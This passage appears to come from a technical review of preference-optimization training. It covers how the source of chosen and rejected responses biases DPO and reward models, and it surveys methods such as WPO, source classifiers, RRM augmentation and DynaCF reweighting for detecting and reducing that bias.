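Pan and colleagues credit the quality of the chosen response rather than source or distance. They trained Tülu-3-8B-SFT on UltraFeedback prompts and used a reward model to sort five responses to each prompt into tiers. When they always rejected the worst response, moving the chosen response from the low tier to the best raised the AlpacaEval score from 25.8% to 36.5%. When they always chose the best response, moving the rejected response from the worst tier to the second best lowered the score only to 33.6%.

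A better chosen response also widens the quality gap, so a second test varied the two separately. Raising chosen quality with the gap held roughly constant added 7.1 to 8.7 points, whereas widening the gap with the same chosen responses added 0.8 to 1.4 points.

This is good evidence for judge-labelled pairs, but it seems to conflict with delta learning, where the same starting model gained nothing extra from better chosen responses once the gap was large enough. The choice of test may explain part of the conflict. Improving the chosen responses added 10.7 points on AlpacaEval and 6.1 on TruthfulQA, but only 1.1 on GSM8K and 0.9 on IFEval. The tiers also mix responses from several sources, and the higher tiers probably contain more from stronger models, so quality and source may have changed together.

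They also tried replacing a tenth of the pairs with "on-policy" ones, which raised the AlpacaEval score from 34.5% to 39.4% when the chosen responses were good, and from 25.8% to 27.7% when they were worse. For each new pair, their algorithm compares the best of eight samples from the model with the dataset's chosen response and uses the reward model to pick the winner. Only one response in each new pair is on-policy, so the two come from different sources. The result supports adding the model's own text to a judged comparison, but it doesn't test pairs in which both responses are on-policy.

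Their other theorem covers the common setup where a stronger source supplies fixed chosen responses and the current model keeps generating new rejected ones. At the start of training, every pair has a weight of one half. The average of $\nabla_\theta \log\pi_\theta(y^-)$ over the model's own samples is zero because its probabilities sum to one. The rejected responses therefore contribute nothing to the gradient on average, which leaves ordinary supervised training on the chosen responses, plus a penalty for leaving the reference model. In their experiments, this version of DPO scored 37.6% on AlpacaEval and supervised training scored 35.8%. The two differed by less than a point on the other benchmarks.

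The gradients from the rejected responses average to zero only if those responses are sampled from the current model. If they are a fixed set from the starting model, the average stops being zero as soon as training changes the model, and DPO keeps pushing the model away from its old text. This could be why GPT-4-turbo's answers improved Llama under supervised training but made it worse when DPO paired them with Llama's original answers as the rejected responses.

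### Weighting pairs towards the current policy

A developer who has only off-policy data can give more weight to the pairs that the current model might have written. Zhou, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *WPO*, start from an imaginary procedure. The current model samples two responses to a prompt. If that pair is in the dataset, it keeps the dataset's label, and otherwise the procedure discards it. A pair would then survive in proportion to the product of its two probabilities, so weighted preference optimization multiplies each pair's DPO loss by that product:

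$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{WPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\Big[w(y^+)\,w(y^-)\,\log\sigma\big(\hat r(y^+)-\hat r(y^-)\big)\Big], \qquad w(y)=\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$$

Zhou and colleagues treat the weights as constants when computing the gradient. The probability of a long response is far too small to use directly, so they take the geometric mean of its token probabilities. They also divide each token's probability by the expected probability of a token sampled from the model, which keeps the weights of the model's own samples close to 1.

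On UltraFeedback, WPO raised the AlpacaEval score from DPO's 20.6% to 24.4% for a Mistral model and from 28.2% to 33.8% for Llama-3-8B-Instruct. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that WPO doesn't fully close the gap to on-policy training. In their comparison of data sources, outside responses worked slightly better for Mistral, while on-policy responses worked better for Llama.

Weighting by the rejected response alone worked about as well as weighting by both, while weighting by the chosen response alone usually did worse than plain DPO. This makes sense, since lowering a response's probability changes the model's behaviour only if the model might have written it. But a developer who therefore uses the model's own responses as the rejected ones, and also wants the best possible chosen responses, may end up pairing them with a stronger model's answers. If no judge compares the responses, these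 pairs make it easiest for the model to learn the source instead of quality.

Zhou and colleagues got their highest scores from a mixture of this kind, with five samples from the model and one from GPT-4-turbo for each prompt. They did use a judge. It was a reward model in the best run (Gemma-2-9B, 76.7% on AlpacaEval) and GPT-4-turbo itself in the Mistral and Llama runs. But AlpacaEval compares responses with GPT-4-turbo's, so we can't tell from the scores how much of the gain came from sounding more like GPT-4-turbo.

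WPO does nothing about a label that follows the source. Take any two responses $a$ and $b$ in source-labelled data. WPO multiplies the pair with $a$ chosen and its reverse by the same $w(a)\,w(b)$, which cancels from the odds in the proof of the density-ratio theorem:

$$\frac{w(a)\,w(b)\,p^+(a)\,p^-(b)}{w(a)\,w(b)\,p^+(b)\,p^-(a)} = \frac{p^+(a)\,p^-(b)}{p^+(b)\,p^-(a)}$$

The best score is still the log density ratio. In the lists and correctness example, 810 of 1,000 pairs have a list chosen over a plain answer and 10 have the reverse. If the current model's weights are 0.2 for a list and 0.8 for a plain answer, each of these pairs is multiplied by 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16, so they count as 129.6 and 1.6 pairs. The odds are still 81 to 1, and the weight on lists is still 4.39. Weighting can change how quickly a model learns this, or what a limited model settles on, but not which response the data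 favour.

WPO doesn't fully correct for distance either. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains that a proper importance weight divides the current model's probability of a response by that of the model that wrote it. WPO leaves out the denominator, which is right only if that model gave every response the same probability. WPO still consistently beat DPO in the paper's experiments, so its benefit may not come only from imitating on-policy data.

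Including the denominator doesn't fix source-labelled pairs. When a judge decides the label, the proper weight is the same whichever response wins, so weighting changes the mix of pairs but preserves the judge's preferences. When the source decides the label, the proper weight for a pair with $a$ chosen is $\pi_\theta(a)\,\pi_\theta(b)$ divided by $p^+(a)\,p^-(b)$. After weighting, that pair and its reverse both count as $\pi_\theta(a)\,\pi_\theta(b)$, so each response wins half the time. The best score is then zero for both lists and correctness, as it was with the sampling offsets.

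## Detecting and reducing source effects

Weighting pairs towards the current policy does not remove source effects, so a dataset builder has to look for them directly. The builder can check whether a response's source is identifiable from its text and whether a model trained on the pairs uses that information. The answers can differ.

### Predicting the source from the text

The simplest test is to train a classifier to name the source of a response. Sun, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models*, collected 11,000 responses from each of several models, using the same prompts within each group of models. They fine-tuned a text-embedding model on 10,000 responses per model and tested it on the rest:

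| Sources to tell apart | Accuracy | Guessing |
|---|---|---|
| Five chat models from different companies | 97.1% | 20% |
| Gemma-2-9B and Mistral-7B | 99.9% | 50% |
| Qwen2.5-7B before and after instruction training | 96.8% | 50% |
| Qwen2.5 with 14 and 72 billion parameters | 85.5% | 50% |
| Qwen2.5 with 14 and 32 billion parameters | 63.1% | 50% |
| Llama-3.1-8B with two different sampling methods | 50.0% to 59.6% | 50% |

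Models from one family are harder to tell apart, which supports delta learning's practice of taking both responses from the same family. But the two models in Olmo 3's pair have 32 and 0.6 billion parameters, a much larger gap than any in this table.

Removing the obvious clues does little to hide which model wrote a response. With four open models, a classifier's accuracy fell from 96.3% to 93.0% when the prompt asked for one short paragraph, and to 91.4% when it asked for plain text. It was still 88.9% after the researchers removed punctuation and shuffled the words. Using only the first token gave about 50% accuracy, twice the rate of guessing. When GPT-4o mini paraphrased every response, a classifier trained on the paraphrases reached 92.2%. These results make it less surprising that correcting length and format markers didn't restore safety in *More is Less*.

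The test needs a record of each response's source, which many published datasets lack. A builder can train the classifier to predict chosen or rejected instead, as Wang and colleagues did, but then it may be detecting quality rather than source. Low accuracy also doesn't prove that the data is safe. A classifier relying on the earlier greeting, which one source used 55% of the time and the other 45%, would be only 55% accurate, yet DPO could train a model to use the greeting in nearly every response.

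For judged pairs, it also helps to calculate how well the source alone predicts the label. Gemma won about 70% of Huang and Goyal's judged pairs, so a model that always picked Gemma's response would be right on about 70% of new ones. A reward model trained on such data has to do clearly better than that before its accuracy is evidence that it has learned anything beyond the source.

### Hiding the prompt or the end of the response

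In *RRM*, Liu, Xiong and colleagues (2024) suggest replacing the prompt with an unrelated one to estimate how much a preference depends on the responses alone. A simpler version is to train a reward model that takes only the responses as input and measure its accuracy on new pairs. In the running example of lists and correctness, format alone gives 90% accuracy on the source-labelled pairs, but only 56% when a judge who ignores format supplies the labels.

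Some faults, such as rudeness or an arithmetic slip, are visible without the prompt, so high accuracy on a test that hides the prompt may not come from source habits. The test also misses habits that are visible only alongside the prompt, such as repeating the question. Running the same test on pairs where both responses come from the same source, for the same prompts, gives a useful comparison. If accuracy is much lower on those pairs, much of the original accuracy came from differences between the sources, in style or in general quality.

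Another test cuts off the end of every response. Qi, Qiu and colleagues (2025), in *Shallow Preference Signals*, trained reward models on the opening part of each response and measured their accuracy on RewardBench, a standard set of preference pairs:

| Training data | Full responses | First 50% | First 40% | First 33% | First 25% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork | 75.9% | 75.9% | 76.4% | 70.0% | 69.9% |
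| UltraFeedback | 73.9% | 73.3% | 71.9% | 70.2% | 63.6% |
| RLHFlow | 66.0% | 72.2% | 69.7% | 62.4% | 55.6% |
| SHP (human-written) | 70.1% | 70.6% | 69.9% | 68.8% | 67.1% |

DPO gave a similar result. Training on the first half of each Skywork response produced an AlpacaEval score of 25.2%, compared with 24.9% for full responses and 21.5% for the untrained model. Scores in individual categories changed more than the totals, though. When trained on half of each response, the Skywork reward model scored 7.6 points lower on ordinary chat and 7.3 points higher on reasoning.

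Early tokens therefore carry much of the preference signal and much of the information about who wrote the response. But the opening can also reveal quality, because a good answer often states its conclusion first. The SHP result supports this reading because it shows the same pattern in responses written by people. Truncation would be more informative about source if a builder kept only the first few tokens and compared mixed-source pairs with same-source pairs.

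### Testing the trained model

A reward model trained on mixed-source pairs often has to rank several responses from one model later, so accuracy on judged same-source pairs is a natural test. It can miss the problem, however. Take a reward model with the weights that source-labelled pairs produced in the running example, 4.39 for a list and 0.98 for a correct answer. It would rank 92% of new source-labelled pairs in the labelled order. On pairs with exactly one correct answer, it would prefer the correct one at these rates:

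| Test pair | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Both answers from A, which uses lists 90% of the time | 91% |
| Both answers from a model that uses lists half the time | 75% |
| One from each source, A's answer correct | 99% |
| One from each source, B's answer correct | 19% |

Two answers from source A usually have the same format, so a preference for lists seldom matters when comparing them. It matters most when the weaker source has the better answer. Argilla's rescoring of orca_dpo_pairs found about 2,000 such pairs, which could serve as a test set. The answers in these pairs also tend to be close in quality, with noisier labels, so a fair test would compare them with equally close pairs in which the stronger source won.

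A reward model's clear preference for one source may not come from its preference pairs. According to *RewardBench 2* (2025), reward models slightly favour text from the language model they were built on, even when they are grouped by training data. Training data also has an effect, since reward models trained on Tülu's preference data favoured Tülu's responses more than those trained on Skywork's data did. A builder can isolate the effect of the pairs by training the same starting model on different pairs, or on the same pairs with swapped labels, as Blank and colleagues did.

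Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, examined five reward models and found that they reward or penalise responses for resembling particular models' writing. The researchers reduced biases related to length and expressions of uncertainty after training by finding the direction in the network's internal activations that corresponds to each trait and removing it. They class sensitivity to a model's style among the biases that are hard to correct this way. They also found that several recent reward models penalise long answers, sometimes preferring a short wrong answer to a long correct one. Developers had trained these models on data curated to remove the preference for length, so correcting a bias can produce the opposite one.

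A classifier can compare a DPO-trained language model's responses with those of the sources. Sun and colleagues did something similar after supervised training. They fine-tuned one copy of Qwen2.5-7B on Llama's responses and another on Gemma's, and a classifier told the two copies apart 98.9% of the time.

### Why a recognisable source may do no harm

A classifier's accuracy measures whether a shortcut is available. If each source wins half its comparisons against equally good answers, a model gains nothing from recognising the source. Even when the source does predict the label, the pairs may teach something useful. *Patterning in Practice* (Wang, Donoway and Murfet, 2026) examined magpie_ultra, a part of the Skywork data in which an instruction-trained model wrote the chosen responses and an untuned base model wrote the rejected ones. Such sources are nearly always distinguishable, but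 the paper estimates that giving most of these pairs more weight would improve accuracy on a benchmark designed to penalise reliance on style.

Shuieh, Singhal and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Post-Training Language Models*, planted irrelevant patterns in 10% or 90% of the training data. In one mathematics dataset, for instance, correct solutions in the affected pairs always contained certain common words and the rejected ones never did. They trained three Llama models, with 3, 8 and 70 billion parameters, on nine datasets and tested them on a wider range of questions. The table shows average accuracy with 10% and then 90% of the data affected, leaving out two instruction tasks on which most models scored close to zero:

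| Planted pattern | DPO | Supervised training |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics: certain words in correct solutions | 77.5% → 78.1% | 55.1% → 56.7% |
| Mathematics: all correct answers between 1 and 5 | 78.7% → 77.9% | 53.8% → 64.3% |
| Questions on a passage: certain words in correct answers | 30.5% → 30.7% | 46.6% → 46.9% |
| Questions on a passage: a date in correct answers | 31.1% → 30.2% | 39.9% → 42.3% |
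| Questions on a passage: answers only from its later part | 30.5% → 30.1% | 43.9% → 32.0% |
| Questions on a passage: "no answer" always chosen | 30.9% → 28.4% | 46.5% → 10.8% |
| Instructions: only three words allowed | 40.1% → 37.1% | 38.5% → 32.9% |

KTO, a relative of DPO, was usually as stable, but its accuracy fell from 30.7% to 20.0% when "no answer" was always chosen.

The experiment shows that heavy contamination needn't reduce accuracy. It is weaker evidence that the models ignored the patterns, because a model can put a date in every answer and still answer correctly. The experiment also has no clean baseline, since all 162 models had trained on contaminated data. If a feature never appears in rejected responses, its best weight is infinite whether 10% or 90% of the chosen responses have it, though the model learns it faster at 90%.

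Liu and colleagues measured a planted trait directly. They added "Sure, here is the response:" to a tenth of the chosen responses and trained a reward model on the result. They then added the same phrase to some of another model's responses, and the reward model favoured responses with the phrase when picking the best of 8 or 64. To detect source effects, a builder therefore has to measure the sources' habits as well as accuracy.

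### Putting each source on both sides

The surest way to avoid source bias is to sample both responses from the same source and have a judge compare them. The sampling temperature can vary, since Sun and colleagues' classifier identified which of five temperatures had produced a model's response only 37.9% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. But if the chosen response always came from the lower temperature, differences in temperature would introduce source bias too.

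If a builder wants to use two models, both should appear among the chosen and the rejected responses equally often. A small example shows what this costs. Suppose quality scores follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1 for each source, and A's average is 1 point above B's. A perfect judge always picks the better of two responses. Quality is measured from B's average, and asymmetry is the measure $A$ defined earlier:

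| Pairs | Average quality gap | Average chosen quality | Asymmetry |
|---|---|---|---|
| One response from each source, A always chosen | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1 |
| One response from each source, judged | 1.40 | 1.20 | 0.52 |
| Both from A on half the prompts, both from B on the rest, judged | 1.13 | 1.06 | 0 |
| Both from A, judged | 1.13 | 1.56 | 0 |

Balancing the sources reduces the quality gap by about a fifth compared with judged mixed pairs, but extra sampling can make up for this. If we sample four responses per prompt and pair the best with the worst, the gap is 2.38 with two responses from each source and 2.06 with all four from one source. Sampling five from one source raises it to 2.33. In this example there is little reason to use B, because pairs from A alone have the same gap as the balanced design and their chosen responses are better. B becomes useful if A rarely makes the mistakes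 that the model needs to learn to avoid.

Adding same-source pairs to mixed ones helps less than replacing the mixed ones. In the running example with the judge who cares only about correctness, a model that couldn't recognise correctness gave lists a weight of 0.30. If half the pairs were same-source, split equally between A and B, the weight would fall only to about 0.25, because each source is consistent in its format and few of the added pairs would compare a list with a plain answer. Ties between the sources would correct the weight more directly, and minimal revisions would leave fewer of the sources' habits for the model to learn.

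A builder should balance the sources before the judge sees the pairs. Deleting some of A's wins afterwards, until each source wins half the time, would reduce the weight of 0.30 to zero. But it would also give a model that does recognise correctness a preference against lists, which it didn't have before. Among equally good answers, A's would win only 42% of the time, which corresponds to a weight of about −0.3 on lists. An offset for the deletions would correct this.

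### Adding responses from other prompts

RRM (robust reward model) adds comparisons to the training data without changing the original labels. For each prompt, Liu and colleagues draw two other examples at random and use their four responses to make 14 new comparisons. In eight of them, one of the prompt's own responses beats a borrowed one, even if the prompt's own response was originally rejected. In the other six, two borrowed responses tie. These comparisons are meant to teach the model that a response has to fit the prompt, and that style doesn't make an irrelevant response better.

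They trained a first reward model from Gemma-2-9B on 700,000 ordinary pairs. It scored a random half of the new comparisons, and they kept those on which its predicted probability was off by at least 0.2. Training on the resulting 2.4 million examples raised accuracy on RewardBench from 80.6% to 84.2%. Accuracy rose on difficult chat (51.5% to 65.6%) and safety (78.5% to 83.9%) but fell on reasoning (94.6% to 90.6%). Using the new reward model instead of the first to label responses for DPO raised the length-controlled AlpacaEval score from 33.5% to 52.5%. ODIN, a method that corrects only for length, reached 48.3%, so controlling length may account for most of that improvement. The new reward model was also less likely to prefer responses containing the planted phrase "Sure, here is the response:". *Adversarial Training of Reward Models* (2025) also reports that the augmentation is effective.

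None of these tests measured whether the model still favoured a particular source. In principle, the method could help even with source-labelled pairs. Suppose a reward model has one weight for lists, one for correctness and a large one for relevance. When all 14 comparisons are added to the running example, the best weight on lists falls from 4.39 to about 0.3, because the ties often compare a borrowed list with a borrowed plain answer. The weight on correctness falls only from 0.98 to about 0.9, because a borrowed answer isn't correct for the new prompt, whoever wrote it.

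This depends on the model applying what it learns from irrelevant responses to relevant ones. A more flexible model could learn that lists matter only when the answer is on topic, and keep the full 4.39. The ties also reduce the weight on good qualities that don't depend on the prompt, such as clear prose, but leave in place habits that do depend on it, such as paraphrasing the question. In practice the ties contributed little, since the AlpacaEval score was still 51.7% without them.

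### Reweighting pairs that depend on style

Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *DynaCF*, keep the original pairs and reduce the weight of those whose ranking depends on style. Before training, simple rules edit each chosen response to remove Markdown, cut repetition or tone down confident wording. During training, the current reward model scores the original and the edited versions. Let $m$ be the original margin between the chosen and rejected response, and $m_k$ the margin after edit $k$. The pair's sensitivity and weight are

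$$s = \text{average of } |m - m_k| \;+\; \mu \times \text{share of edits with } m_k < 0, \qquad w = \max(0.1,\; 1 - s)$$

where $\mu$ sets the penalty for edits that reverse the ranking. The weight multiplies the pair's ordinary Bradley-Terry loss. Recomputing it throughout training is essential. Weights calculated once, before training, lowered accuracy from 69.0% to 66.4%, while the full method raised it to 73.1%.

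These figures come from RM-Bench, which presents right and wrong answers in three styles: short, detailed, and detailed with Markdown. The right answer is more elaborate in the Easy split, the styles match in Normal, and the wrong answer is more elaborate in Hard. A model that relies on style therefore does well on Easy and badly on Hard.

*Patterning in Practice* uses RM-Bench to choose the weights as well as to test them. The researchers first train an ordinary reward model and sample many slightly different versions of its parameters that also fit the training data. For each training pair $z$ and each split $i$, they estimate a susceptibility:

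$$\chi_i(z) = -\,\text{Cov}\big[\phi_i,\; \ell_z - L\big]$$

Here $\phi_i$ is the loss on the split, $\ell_z$ is the loss on the pair, and $L$ is the average training loss. The covariance is taken across the sampled versions. A negative value means giving the pair more weight should lower the loss on that split. The researchers then specify the change they want, such as a higher loss on Easy and a lower one on Hard. They solve for the smallest set of weight changes predicted to produce it, and retrain. If a weight is negative, they swap the pair's labels.

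| Reward model and training | Easy | Normal | Hard | RewardBench 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, ordinary | 91.3% | 74.4% | 41.3% | 63.5% |
| Qwen3-4B, DynaCF | 91.1% | 78.2% | 50.0% | 66.1% |
| Qwen3-8B, ordinary | 90.3% | 76.6% | 49.8% | 67.9% |
| Qwen3-8B, DynaCF | 90.4% | 78.0% | 54.4% | 68.0% |
| Gemma 2 9B, ordinary | 87.6% | 70.6% | 42.4% | 77.4% |
| Gemma 2 9B, susceptibilities for 3 splits | 73.6% | 69.1% | 56.6% | 76.0% |
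| Gemma 2 9B, susceptibilities for 15 splits | 82.0% | 71.2% | 52.6% | 73.1% |

Guessing gives 50%, so on the Hard split the smaller Qwen model went from being misled by style to doing no better than chance. DynaCF barely lowered accuracy on Easy and took about 12% more computation. The susceptibility method raised Hard accuracy more, but its simplest form lowered Easy accuracy by 14 points, and estimating the susceptibilities took about 2,000 hours on B200 graphics processors. The same weights also worked for Gemma models with 2 and 27 billion parameters, but raised Hard accuracy by only 2.8 points for Llama-3.1-8B.

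Weighting individual pairs lets researchers trace side effects. With three splits, accuracy fell by 44.1 points on Easy pairs about safe requests that a model should answer. Wang, Donoway and Murfet found that the method had reduced the weight of 2,112 pairs in which a long answer was preferred to a short refusal. When they restored those weights, the loss shrank to 13.3 points and the gain on Hard remained. The version with 15 splits, which separates five kinds of prompt, largely avoided the problem but swapped the labels of 18.1% of pairs.

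Both methods target length, formatting and similar traits, and neither paper tests whether the reward model still scores responses higher for coming from a particular source. DynaCF would need edits that replace one model's style with another's while preserving the content, and the paraphrasing result suggests this is hard. It also gives every pair a weight of at least 0.1. In the running example, the 810 pairs in which a list beats a plain answer would therefore count as 81, against 10 in which the plain answer wins. The weight on lists would fall from 4.39 to 2.09, which is still more than twice the weight on correctness.

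The susceptibility method reduced the weight of one source-labelled set, magpie_ultra, because its pairs helped more on Easy than on Hard. This was a side effect of targeting style, and the pairs that lost weight were mostly useful. A builder could target source directly by replacing the Easy and Hard splits with pairs that the stronger source wins and pairs that the weaker source wins. The second split requires pairs in which a judge preferred the weaker source's response, and a purely source-labelled dataset has none.
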